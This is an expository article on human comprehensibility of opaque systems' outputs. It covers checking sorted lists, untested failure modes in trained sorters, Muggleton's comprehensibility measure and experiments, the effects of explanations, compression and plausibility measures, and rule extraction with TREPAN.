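# Human comprehensibility as a test for the outputs of opaque systems

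## Opaque systems, their outputs and what there is to understand

An opaque system is one whose steps from input to output no person can follow, even when people can inspect every step. Large neural networks are the best-known example. Anyone with the file can read the numbers inside a trained network, but almost nobody can tell from them how the network arrives at an answer. Evolution and automated proof search also produce things that are hard to follow in much the same way. People rely on such things anyway, so researchers ask how much of a result people can understand or check when they can't follow the process behind it, and whether anyone should accept a result that no person understands.

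In *Search versus design*, an essay on two ways of doing engineering, Alex Flint gives a simple example. Suppose someone who has never heard of a sorting algorithm needs lists of integers sorted from smallest to largest, and a single wrong list will kill people. They could train a neural network, and the conditions for machine learning would be close to ideal, since they know exactly what a sorted list is, can generate unlimited examples and know what kinds of input to expect. Even if the network passed every test, Flint would not deploy it without first taking it apart. It has millions or perhaps billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and any set of tests has a longest list and a largest integer, so nobody has checked how the network handles anything longer or larger. Flint goes on to make a general argument about trust, but the example is useful even to someone who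 rejects that argument, because it describes a network that nobody can read but whose individual answers anyone can check.

### Checking one list

Suppose a neural network is given 31, 7, 19, 7, 2 to sort and returns 2, 7, 7, 19, 31. A person can check the order with four comparisons: 2 is no larger than 7, 7 is no larger than 7, 7 is no larger than 19, and 19 is no larger than 31. They can then check that the numbers are the same by crossing off each number in the answer against one in the input, which leaves none on either side. These two checks show that the answer is right, and they require no knowledge of neural networks.

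The check must cover both the order of the list and the items in it. The list 2, 7, 19, 31 is in order but is missing a 7, while the unchanged input has all the right numbers in the wrong order. *Lecture 11* of a UC Davis course that covers program checking states the second condition in terms of multisets, which are collections in which repeats count. Real systems sometimes meet one condition and fail the other. *SortBench* (Herbold, 2025) scored the two separately for seven language models of early 2025. On the easiest lists, Llama 3.1 scored 0.989 out of 1 for order but only 0.709 for keeping the items, because it dropped some and added others. When asked to sort number words such as "one" and "three" alphabetically, o3-mini often converted them to integers and sorted those, so its output was in order but contained the wrong items.

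Together, the two conditions form a specification, a statement of what a correct output must satisfy. A checker is a procedure that tests an output against the specification. According to *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, checking the second condition for a long list takes about as much work as sorting the list, though a certificate (extra material supplied with the output) can make the check much easier.

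### From one list to the next

Suppose the network has sorted a million random lists and passed the check each time. If it fails on a share p of such lists, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent when p is three in a million and n is a million. So a clean record is decent evidence that the failure rate is below roughly three in a million. That would be enough for many purposes, but the network could still fail on the next list, and the estimate only holds for lists from the same source as the test lists. It gives no bound for lists that are longer, or whose numbers are closer together.

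Testing everything is rarely an option. There are 10¹⁵ lists of five integers between 1 and 1,000, so a million tests cover one in a billion of them. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, did the same sum for a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. It had 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Whole classes of critical cases might go untested, Dijkstra warned, and a tester who treats the circuit as a black box has no way of knowing which. A programming assignment at Brown University, in which students write a checker for sorting programs, offers a picture of the worst case: a "perverse" sorter that gives a wrong answer only when the list has 19 elements. (The assignment promises not to use one.)

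Trained sorters can have gaps of this sort even though nobody put them there. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to sort lists of distinct integers. The networks they compared all sorted perfectly at the list length used in training. The researchers then disabled the second of each network's two attention layers, which let it use information from other items in the list. Some networks still sorted as before, while the accuracy of others fell to near zero. Training had produced two different algorithms, which the researchers call single-stage and two-stage, and the ordinary test scores did not distinguish them.

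The single-stage networks had trouble with shuffled runs of consecutive integers, such as 14, 12, 15, 13. For lists of 32 numbers drawn from a range of 256, a random generator produces a fully consecutive list about once in 10³⁹ draws, so a million random tests would have about one chance in 10³³ of including one. On such lists the single-stage networks got 89 per cent of the positions right and the two-stage networks got all of them. Single-stage networks also broke down on lists longer than those in training, where close neighbours become common. The algorithm a network learned depended on its random starting weights, and in one set of 100 training runs only 26 produced two-stage networks. The weakness is not inherent to neural networks, since it disappeared on long lists when the researchers gave each layer two attention heads (units that work in parallel) instead of one. But someone who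 had only the test scores could not have known whether a network had the weakness.

*Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016) gives an older example, a network that got every digit right in more than 99 per cent of sums of long random numbers but failed far more often when a digit had to carry across many places. In random binary inputs, a carry of k places starts at a given position with probability 2⁻ᵏ, or about once in a billion times for 30 places. With hard examples added to its training data, the network usually managed carries of 20 places but still failed at 30.

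Checking a system's answer is therefore different from showing that the system is reliable. A user can run the checker on every list the sorter returns and catch every bad one. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* calls this kind of verification "selfish" because it validates only the runs that actually occur. It doesn't guarantee that the sorter will handle future lists correctly, and in Flint's scenario a rejected answer leaves the user without a sorted list when lives depend on having one.

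To vouch for a system's behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried, someone has to reason about the system itself, which for Dijkstra meant no longer treating it as a black box. This has worked on a small scale. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) took 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest number from a list, worked out how they operated, and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the models' internals. Small errors with no discernible structure accumulated in the proofs, which the researchers name as a key obstacle.

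### Four things a person may understand

"Nobody understands the network" is too coarse a complaint, since several different things are there to be understood. The sorter came out of an optimising process, which is a procedure that generates many candidates and keeps those that score well. Evolution does this with organisms and automated proof search does it with lines of argument. Gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, does it by changing one candidate slightly, over and over, in whatever direction improves the score. The thing that such a process produces is an artefact. An output is whatever someone puts before people for use or judgement, and it may be the artefact itself (a proof, a circuit) or one answer that the artefact gives (a sorted list). A person facing an output may understand:

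- (a) the process that made the artefact;
- (b) the artefact's inner workings;
- (c) a rule that describes its behaviour;
- (d) the specification that its outputs must meet.

Engineers usually have (a) for a trained network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students understand this code perfectly well. The millions of weights that training produces are much harder to understand. Knowing the code also gives only a partial understanding of the training process. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish the opacity of the trained network from the opacity of its training. They argue that someone can know the exact rule for updating the weights and still not understand how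 training unfolds, partly because small differences at the start can grow into large ones. The sorters of Gatmiry and colleagues fit this description, since the same code and the same sequence of training data led to different algorithms.

The inner workings of an opaque system can sometimes be understood too, so the claim that nobody can read a sorting network needs qualifying. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, studied a one-layer network that sorts ten numbers between 0 and 50. In idealised form, one circuit directs attention to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the number just written, a second circuit copies that number to the output, and the two repeat until the list is finished. An analyst can find this mechanism in the weights without having seen the training run. However, knowing the mechanism is not quite the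 same as knowing how the network behaves. The idealised description gives no hint that a version trained on closely spaced numbers would have a considerably higher error score on lists with wider spacing. Networks also quickly become harder to read as layers are added. When Gatmiry and colleagues looked briefly at four-layer sorters, the mechanisms they had found in two-layer ones did not carry over neatly.

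A rule of type (c) needs much less access. Black-box access, meaning only the ability to submit inputs and see outputs, is enough to arrive at "it returns the numbers in ascending order". For the single-stage sorters, a more exact rule would be something like "it sorts correctly unless the numbers are too close together". That rule is true of the network but is plainly not the specification, which describes what the network ought to do. It is easy to confuse what the network does with what it ought to do as long as all the tests pass.

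A good rule does not reveal the mechanism either. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained a standard network on insertion sort, which takes items one at a time and slides each into place among those already sorted. The training rewarded the right intermediate steps as well as the right final list. The researchers then read the network's intermediate states as if they were final answers. Half of the 64 test lists were already sorted by the fourth step, whereas insertion sort itself finished none before the fourteenth. The network had found a shortcut, and a correctly sorted list looks the same whichever procedure produced it.

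The specification is the easiest of the four to understand, at least for sorting. A person can state both conditions before anyone has trained a network, and can apply them without any knowledge of networks.

People can understand how a living thing originated, how it works inside or how it behaves without understanding the other two. Biologists understand natural selection well, but they have studied the internal mechanisms of trees for centuries and, as Flint remarks, are not done. William Harvey described the circulation of the blood in 1628, more than two hundred years before Darwin published an account of how bodies came to be as they are. Farmers had reliable rules about when fruit ripens long before either. Natural selection keeps whatever leaves descendants, but nobody has written a specification that a correct tree must satisfy, so a checker has nothing to test.

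The statement of the theorem and the rules of logic fully specify what a machine-found proof must satisfy. A proof assistant, software that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language, can confirm the result. A mathematician may then accept the theorem without knowing why the argument works or how the search found it.

### Opacity, secrecy and size

A system is opaque when people can't follow how it works, and it may remain so after every restriction on access has gone. People often use "black box" for a different problem, which is that somebody is hiding the system. A lender that scores applicants with three lines of arithmetic and refuses to publish them has a secret system, but anyone who saw the three lines would understand it at once. Lillicrap and Kording stress that researchers have a total description of published neural networks, including every weight and operation,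 and can run any experiment they like on them. In 2019, researchers still could not say how such a network tells a cat from a dog. Interpretability research has progressed since then, including on the small sorters, but that progress took years of analysis.

Size is also a poor guide to opacity. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet Lillicrap and Kording give three rules that are enough never to lose. Flint points out that engineers built search engines, which run to billions of lines of code, in a few years because they could divide the work into parts and describe each part simply. But when Lillicrap and Kording wrote, even the modest networks that recognise handwritten digits did not reduce readily to a form that people find readable. Their criterion is whether a short description exists that is still enough to perform the task. Tic-tac-toe has one, but nobody had found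 one for judging a position in Go. A large system is harder to describe briefly because there is more to account for, but if it has a good short description, it is not opaque in any way that need concern its users.

Sorting is an easy case because the specification is short and anyone can apply it. Many other outputs have a vaguer specification or none, which makes two questions pressing. What can people understand or check when they have only an opaque system's outputs? And when should they demand that an output be comprehensible, meaning that people in a stated group can apply it correctly to new cases after brief study?

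## How comprehensibility is defined and measured

Researchers can measure comprehensibility by showing people a rule and testing whether they can use it. The idea goes back to the AI researcher Donald Michie, who proposed three criteria for learning systems in 1988. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form, such as written rules. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if people who study those rules do better at the task than people who study only the training examples.

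Written rules can still be hard to follow. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) mentions early programs that learned to judge chess endgames and produced decision trees, or branching sequences of questions. The trees were symbolic, as the strong criterion requires, but so complex that chess experts had difficulty understanding them.

For almost thirty years nobody documented a system that met the ultra-strong criterion, mainly because there was no agreed way to measure what people had understood. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues used a definition that makes understanding measurable and tried it on students.

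### A comprehension test for rules

In a school comprehension test, a child reads a short passage and answers questions about it, some of which call for inference. Muggleton and colleagues replace the passage with a program made of logical rules. One of their examples amounts to this:

- p holds between X and Y if p1 holds between X and some Z, and p1 also holds between Z and Y;
- p1 holds between X and Y if X is the father or the mother of Y;
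- John is the father of Mary, and Mary is the mother of Harry.

The relation p holds between John and Harry, with Mary as Z. A reader who works this out may also notice that p1 means "parent" and p means "grandparent".

The comprehensibility of a program P for a population S, written C(S, P), is the mean accuracy with which members of S can use P to classify new cases sampled at random from its domain. They study P briefly beforehand and classify the cases without seeing it again. If people get six out of seven right on average, C(S, P) is about 0.86. Muggleton and colleagues add two measures that are easier to take. Inspection time, T(S, P), is the average time people spend studying the program before using it. Textual complexity, Sz(P), is the number of times relation names (such as p or "father"), function names and variables occur in the program.

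Under this definition, someone who applies a rule perfectly has comprehended it even if they don't know why it is true, while someone who recites it but misapplies it has not. The score doesn't measure fidelity, which is how accurately the rule describes the system it came from.

The definition doesn't allow people to look at the program again, so the score partly measures memory, even though a nurse with a scoring chart on the wall, for example, has no need to memorise it. In the first experiment, however, the students did see each program a second time, next to the first question or the request for a name. Another problem is that a few random questions will usually miss a rare exception that someone has misunderstood, just as random lists can miss the lists that a sorting network fails to sort.

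### Names, helpers and recursion

The first experiment involved 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had all taken a course in Prolog, a language for writing logical rules. They studied programs for four family relations (grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor) and answered seven questions on each. The relation was named p in every program, but some students saw the words "father" and "mother" in the rules, while others saw q1 and q2 instead.

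Each student also saw two of the four programs with a helper relation, p1, which meant "parent", and two without it. Researchers call such a helper an invented predicate, because a learning system can create one to shorten its rules. The helper reduces the great-grandparent program from eight rules, one for each combination of mothers and fathers over three generations, to three rules, one for great-grandparents and two for parents.

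The table gives the textual complexity of each program and the average score of all 78 students. Complexity is counted from the versions with "father" and "mother", and the average score is calculated from the subgroup averages that Muggleton and colleagues report.

| Relation | Symbols without helper | Symbols with helper | Mean score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 5.9 |
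| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 4.2 |

Familiar names helped, but the helper made little difference, even though it cut the great-grandparent program to a quarter of its length. The only sign of a benefit from the helper was on that program, among students who had coded names and had not yet tried to say what p meant. They scored about 1.6 points higher with the helper, a difference that is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09).

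Students who could say what p meant also did much better than those who could not. On the ancestor program, the 32 students who named the relation correctly averaged 5.75, and the 39 who gave a wrong name averaged 3.08. It isn't clear whether knowing the meaning raised their scores, since people who are good at applying a rule may find it easier to recognise. Asking students to think of a name before they answered the questions did not raise their scores.

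The students had the most trouble with the ancestor program, which is short but defines an ancestor recursively, as a parent or a parent of an ancestor. They all took the programs in the same order, with this one last, so tiredness may have contributed. Students who spent longer inspecting the programs also tended to score lower (correlation −0.38), so a long inspection time is a sign of difficulty.

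### A rule that students could use but not find

In the second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a law of an invented chemistry. They gave 22 students some observations and test results and asked them to work out when a reaction was "exothermic". Metagol, a system that learns logical rules from examples, can find the rule from the same material, but only one student wrote it down correctly.

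The researchers left that student out of the scores. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the comprehension test. They then read Metagol's rules and averaged 5.24 on a second test of the same kind. Another 21 students, who had seen the rules from the start, averaged 4.33. So there are concepts that people struggle to discover but can apply fairly well once a person or machine has stated them. The researchers present this as the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning.

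Ai and colleagues later turned the comparison into a formula for the effect of an explanation:

E_ex = (mean score after the explanation) − (mean score after studying examples alone)

The explanation is beneficial if E_ex is above zero and harmful if it is below. The two means should come from separate groups, because people who take two tests may improve with practice. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) includes this requirement in its definition. For the chemistry experiment, E_ex is (4.33 − 1.76) / 7, or about 0.37, which means that an explanation from Metagol raised accuracy by roughly 37 percentage points.

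The size of the gain is uncertain because the baseline is unreliable. Five of the seven questions asked only whether a relation held, so guessing at all five would yield 2.5 right answers on average. The group's mean was only 1.76, which suggests that many students gave up on some of the questions. The gain over guessing would be 0.26. Including the excluded student, who got full marks, would raise the group's mean to 2.00 and make the gain 0.33. The effect is clearly positive with any of these baselines.

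### Explanations that made people perform worse

A correct explanation can also have a negative E_ex, as Ai and colleagues found in 2020 with the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The researchers disguised the game because they had found no consistent effect with ordinary noughts and crosses. Most of the adults already played it well, and the pupils in a German middle school seemed overwhelmed by the amount of information.

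The explanations came from MIPlain, a system that had learned rules for winning. The rules use the idea of a pair, meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. To win in two moves, for example, a player should make a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none, because the opponent can then block only one pair.

The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online with middling starting scores. Everyone answered 15 questions, practised on nine positions and then answered 15 more. During practice, 29 people saw only which moves were right, and the other 29 also saw explanations in words and pictures. The explanations made no observable difference to play in positions that could be won in one move. They improved play where a win took two moves (p = 0.028) and worsened it where a win took three (p = 0.005).

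Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with what they call a cognitive window. The window has two limits, and an explanation helps only if it stays within both:

- People learn a rule by searching among possible rules, and an explanation does harm if the set it belongs to is too large for them to search.
- A rule brings no benefit if applying it takes as much mental work as solving the problem from basic knowledge.

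The estimated size of the search is mⁿ · p^((1+j)n), where n is the number of clauses (single rules) in the explanation, m is the number of templates a clause can follow, p is the number of basic relations and j is the largest number of conditions in a clause. In the Island Game, m was 4, p was 2 and j was 2, so two clauses give 1,024 possibilities and four give about a million. The explanation of how to win in three moves has seven clauses when written out in full, which gives about 34 billion.

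Mental work is measured by counting the symbols a person would have to handle while carrying out the rule. A board position takes 10 symbols, and working out one legal move takes 34. The two-move rule saves work because the person counts pairs instead of looking ahead. The one-move rule amounts to "make a move that wins", which is no easier than spotting the move unaided.

This account fits the results, but it has not yet had a hard test. The researchers estimated how many clauses people could take in (two for the online participants and four for a small group of students) from strategies that participants in the same study wrote down, so the estimates were partly fitted to the results they help explain. All the results also come from one simple game. But the finding that correct rules can make people worse at a task does not depend on the theory, and it is reason enough to test explanations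 on people before relying on them.

### Highly rated explanations that taught nothing

In their earlier trials, the researchers had used templates written by hand to turn learned rules into English. For the 2025 trial, Ai and colleagues used language models to write the explanations. Three models then rated the new explanations above the template-based ones on the Island Game and on a sorting task from another trial. For the new task, the researchers also read the best-rated explanations and chose ones that were technically correct.

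The task was to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. A good first test divides the suspect components evenly. With eight suspects, a test that separates four from four yields one bit of information, while a test that separates one from seven yields about 0.54 bits. Participants were scored on how much information each test they chose would yield. After training on circuits, they also faced two problems with the same structure, finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

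Of the 144 participants in the analysis, 40 learned without explanations, 62 read explanations written by language models and 42 read short ones written by experts. Despite the judges' high ratings, learning did not differ significantly among the three groups on any of the problems (p = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for pipes and 0.41 for lists).

Short explanations may help some people. Among the 56 participants who did well on their first question, those with expert explanations beat both other groups on circuits by about one standard deviation. But the researchers found this by dividing up the sample after the planned analysis had shown no effect, so it needs to be tested in a new trial. They suspect that the models' explanations were too long and complex for the task. The judges had not been told to penalise length or complexity.

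The trial used models from early 2025, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write the explanations, and current models might do better. No one was taught the Island Game or the sorting task with the new explanations, so their effect on people can't be compared directly with that of the templates. The result is better evidence about the judges than about the models that wrote the explanations, because it shows that an explanation can get high marks and still give learners no advantage.

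### Shorter rules

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so designers of learning systems often use a simpler measure. The most common measure is length. Designers count the rules in a model, or the conditions in each rule, and treat the smaller model as more comprehensible.

There is some evidence that larger models are harder to understand, from experiments reviewed in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019). Huysmans and colleagues (2011) found that people answered questions more slowly, less accurately and with less confidence as models grew, although the link was weaker in parts of their study. Piltaver and colleagues (2016) found a clear relationship between the size of decision trees and their comprehensibility.

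Length is a much less reliable measure when the models differ in kind. The Osnabrück students scored lowest on the ancestor program, which has about 30 symbols, and highest on the great-grandparent program, which has 96 without its helper. A short rule can also take a lot of work to apply. Fürnkranz and colleagues borrow an example from the cartoonist Randall Munroe, in which a driver is told to take every left turn except those leading to a prime-numbered highway or a street named after a president. This may be the shortest description of the route, but most drivers would find it hard to follow.

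Layout also affects comprehensibility. In a decision list, each rule applies only if no earlier rule did, whereas in a decision set each rule applies independently. Muggleton and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people described a category three times as accurately when they worked from a decision set rather than a decision list. Length is probably best used only as a rough guide for comparing versions of the same model in the same format.

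### Compression with a shared library

Comprehension is harder to test for a mathematical proof, since a proof has no obvious "new cases" for readers to classify. In response to complaints that recent AI proofs offer no insight, Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, proposes measuring a proof's size relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. A proof that mentions a group, for instance, need not spell out what a group is, so the definition adds nothing to its size.

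Letovsky had tried something similar with software in a 1980s doctoral thesis, using a program that replaced familiar patterns in code with short references to a library. Naming an argument that occurs several times can also shorten a proof, and Letovsky suspects that AI systems make proofs needlessly long by not doing this. Letovsky accepts that there may be other criteria, but thinks that many of the usual ones, such as elegance and simplicity, often amount to size.

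*Compression Is All You Need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of compression. In number notation, for example, someone who could only count in ones would need 999 symbols to write 999. With names for ten and a hundred, they need only 27: nine hundreds, nine tens and nine ones. In general, a number up to r takes at most 9(log₁₀ r + 1) symbols, so each new name for a power of ten lets people write numbers ten times as large with at most nine more symbols.

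Aksenov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in MathLib, a library of about 460,000 definitions and theorems written for the proof assistant Lean. For each entry they compared the wrapped length, which is the number of tokens (words and symbols) on the page, with the unwrapped length, which is the number of basic symbols after expanding every definition. The longest entry unwraps to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. Each extra layer of definitions beneath an entry roughly doubles the unwrapped length, but the median wrapped length stays at roughly 50 to 120 tokens however many layers there are. They argue that the mathematics people discover and value is the small part of all formal mathematics that compresses in this way. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026), a related paper, proposes that AI systems exploring mathematics look for compressible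 regions, because these are "most likely to be fruitful and explicable".

There are several reasons not to equate compression with comprehensibility. Aksenov and colleagues say that nobody has yet systematically compared their measures with human judgments, and they were trying to measure mathematical interest, not comprehensibility. They also show that one of their measures, the length of a proof divided by the length of its statement, can mislead. Take the statement that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than k symbols. The statement is brief even when k is astronomically large, but any proof of it must be at least about the square root of k symbols long. Theorems of this kind therefore get enormous scores, although few mathematicians would care about any one of them.

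A more basic difficulty is that readers differ in what they know. One MathLib entry on vector bundles, a topic in geometry, is seven tokens long but expands to about 10⁴⁸ symbols when its definitions are written out, so it is short only for someone who already knows them. Muggleton and colleagues call a relation's name public for a population if everyone in it already knows the relation, and private otherwise. In their experiment, a private name, p1, made a program four times shorter but had little effect on scores. Most students did well on that program anyway, which left little room for improvement, but the result doesn't support the idea that compression is enough. Size relative to a library is a promising measure for readers who know the library, but for other readers the measure should also include the time it takes to learn the library.

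### People's own ratings

Another easy method is to ask people how comprehensible they find a model. In a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson, which Fürnkranz and colleagues review, 100 students compared models from two subject areas. They rated the larger models as more comprehensible when the subject was labour relations, which they were expected to know something about, but the smaller ones as more comprehensible when it was contact lenses. The ratings seem to depend on the students' knowledge of the subject as well as on the models. They also don't show whether students could use the models they called comprehensible.

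Ratings are better evidence of a different property, plausibility. Fürnkranz and colleagues separate three things that people often run together:

- A model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases.
- It is more justifiable if it conflicts less with what they already know.
- It is more plausible if they are more likely to accept it.

The rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones is easy to apply, but it conflicts with what people know about weather. The rule that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is also easy to apply and agrees with experience, yet few people would accept it as an explanation of a forecast.

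In a study of what makes rules plausible, online workers made 1,002 judgments about which rule in a pair was more plausible. The 158 pairs covered traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. The two rules usually differed in length, and in most pairs they were about equally accurate. The workers did not generally prefer shorter rules. They tended to prefer the longer rule for cities (a rank correlation of 0.20 between length and preference) and mushrooms (0.37), and length made no significant difference for accidents or films.

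Some of that preference seems to have come from people finding rules convincing while misunderstanding them. People may take "and" to add groups together, as in "she invited friends and colleagues", but in a rule it narrows the group to those who are both. When the researchers repeated the test with workers who had passed questions on this point, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) and weakened for mushrooms (0.28). More workers failed the entry quiz in this version, so the two sets of workers may also have differed in other ways.

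In a further test on films, workers saw how often each rule was right and how many films it covered. They favoured rules with a higher success rate but paid no noticeable attention to the number of films. In one pair, the first rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52 per cent) and the second for 29 of 55 (53 per cent). The second figure is much less certain because it comes from so few films. Whether people accept a rule is worth knowing, but it is a poor guide to whether they can apply the rule or whether the rule is right.

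### Comprehensible to whom, and after how long

C(S, P) includes a population because a program's comprehensibility depends on who reads it. Before the Osnabrück experiment, Muggleton and colleagues tested the family programs on 16 computer science students at Imperial College London who had a strong background in logic and Prolog. Thirteen of them answered every question correctly. At Osnabrück, where students had less experience, the average score on the ancestor program was about 4.2 out of 7. The comparison is loose, since the London students worked on paper and the Osnabrück students worked online, but the ancestor program was evidently much more comprehensible to the London students.

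Training and the order of lessons also affect the score. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people with no programming background to sort objects by merge sort, a method that repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones. People who learned to merge before learning to sort understood the material better than those taught in the opposite order. Some of them rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller ones. A low score may therefore mean only that people lacked a preliminary lesson.

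Study time is the least precise part of the definition. Muggleton and colleagues specify "brief study" without setting a time limit, and their chemistry experiment took about 20 minutes in all. Twenty minutes is reasonable for a rule that a clerk must learn at work, but a mathematician may need months to understand a difficult proof. By the 20-minute standard, most advanced mathematics would count as incomprehensible even to mathematicians. A requirement that an output be comprehensible is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who must be able to use the output, what they already know and how long they have to study it.

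## Extracting rules from a system's outputs

A comprehension test needs a written rule, and most opaque systems don't come with one. A network that decides on loans, for example, just returns yes or no. Rule extraction produces a rule by fitting a readable rule, tree or formula to the system's inputs and outputs. The result is called a surrogate because it imitates the system. If the network refuses most applicants whose debts exceed half their income, a surrogate might contain that rule, and a clerk could learn it in a minute. It is less clear what the clerk would then know about the network, because a surrogate can match nearly all of a system's answers and still be wrong about how the system reaches them.

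### Reading the units or querying the network

Decompositional extraction methods turn each unit inside the network into a rule and then combine the rules. A unit in a simple network adds up its weighted inputs and switches on if the total passes a threshold. For example, if a unit has a threshold of 3 and three inputs, each either 0 or 1 and with a weight of 2, it switches on when at least two inputs are 1.

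This approach requires access to the weights, and it works only if the units behave roughly like switches. In their mid-1990s paper *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik report that methods of this kind typically produced rule sets far too complex to comprehend. Part of the problem was that each rule was a list of conditions that all had to hold. In that format, "at least two of these three" takes three rules, and "at least five of these ten" takes 252.

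Other methods query the network with inputs, record the outputs and learn a rule from these pairs alone. Researchers call them "pedagogical" because the network serves as a teacher for a second, more readable learner. These methods work on any system that returns answers, whatever is inside it, but they describe only its behaviour.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik's own method, TREPAN, is pedagogical. It produces a decision tree. Ordinary tree-learning programs work from a fixed set of examples and divide them at every branch, so they choose the last questions on the basis of very few cases. TREPAN can generate as many new inputs as it needs and get the network's answers to them. It works as follows:

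1. **Label the examples.** TREPAN submits every training example to the network and records the network's answer in place of the true one. The tree starts as a single node that holds all the examples.
2. **Choose where to grow.** For each unfinished node, TREPAN multiplies the share of cases that reach it by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree. It expands the node with the highest product. A node that 10 per cent of cases reach, with disagreement on half of them, scores 0.05. It comes before a node that 40 per cent reach, with disagreement on a tenth of them, which scores 0.04.
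3. **Generate extra inputs.** If the node has too few examples (fewer than 1,000 in the experiments), TREPAN makes up more. Each new input has to fit the questions already answered on the way to the node, such as "over 60" and "high blood pressure". TREPAN draws the remaining values at random, according to how common they are in the training data, and the network labels the result.
4. **Choose a question.** TREPAN finds the single yes-or-no question that best separates the network's answers. It then tries adding conditions, so that the question may become "do at least two of these three conditions hold?", and keeps the additions that improve the separation.
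5. **Decide which branches are finished.** TREPAN queries the network about inputs that reach each new branch. If it can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of them get the same answer, the branch ends there. Otherwise the branch joins the list of unfinished nodes.
6. **Repeat or stop.** The process goes back to step 2 until no unfinished nodes remain or the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 questions in the experiments.

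In step 3, TREPAN models each feature separately, so the inputs it makes up can combine values that rarely or never occur together, such as an adult's height and a baby's weight. The tree then partly describes how the network handles inputs that nobody will submit. TREPAN also needs a sample of training data, which is slightly more than black-box access.

### Fidelity, accuracy, consistency and coverage

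Researchers judge surrogates by several measures:

- **Fidelity** is the share of cases on which the surrogate gives the same answer as the system.
- **Accuracy** is the share of cases on which a model, whether surrogate or system, gives the true answer.
- **Consistency** is the share of cases on which surrogates from separate runs of the extraction method agree with one another.
- **Coverage** is the share of cases for which the surrogate gives any answer at all.

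Low coverage can make fidelity look better than it is. If a set of rules applies to 600 of 1,000 cases and matches the system on 588 of those, its fidelity is 98 per cent on the cases it covers but only 59 per cent on all 1,000.

Fidelity and accuracy can also come apart. Take 1,000 cases with two possible answers, and suppose that the system is right on 920 of them and the rule agrees with the system on 940. They disagree on the other 60, and since there are only two answers, one of them must be right each time. If the system is right on w of those 60 cases, the rule is right on 60 − w of them, and its total number of right answers is

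920 − w + (60 − w) = 980 − 2w.

Since w can be anything from 0 to 60, the rule's accuracy may be anywhere from 86 to 98 per cent. If the disagreements fell at random, the system would be right in about 55 of them, and the rule would be about 87 per cent accurate.

Fidelity is 94 per cent at both extremes, but they would mean very different things to someone looking for the system's mistakes. At 98 per cent accuracy, the rule gives the right answer in 60 of the 80 cases the system got wrong, so it leaves out three-quarters of the system's mistakes. At 86 per cent, the rule repeats all 80 mistakes and adds 60 of its own.

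Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, finding promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), finding DNA that codes for proteins, and identifying US Congress members' parties from their votes. They compared its trees with those of C4.5, a standard program that fits trees directly to the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
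|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They had only 9 to 12 questions on average, but those questions were more complicated than C4.5's. When Craven and Shavlik counted every condition, the TREPAN trees were slightly or considerably larger on three of the four tasks. The researchers used size as a stand-in for comprehensibility and did not test the trees on people.

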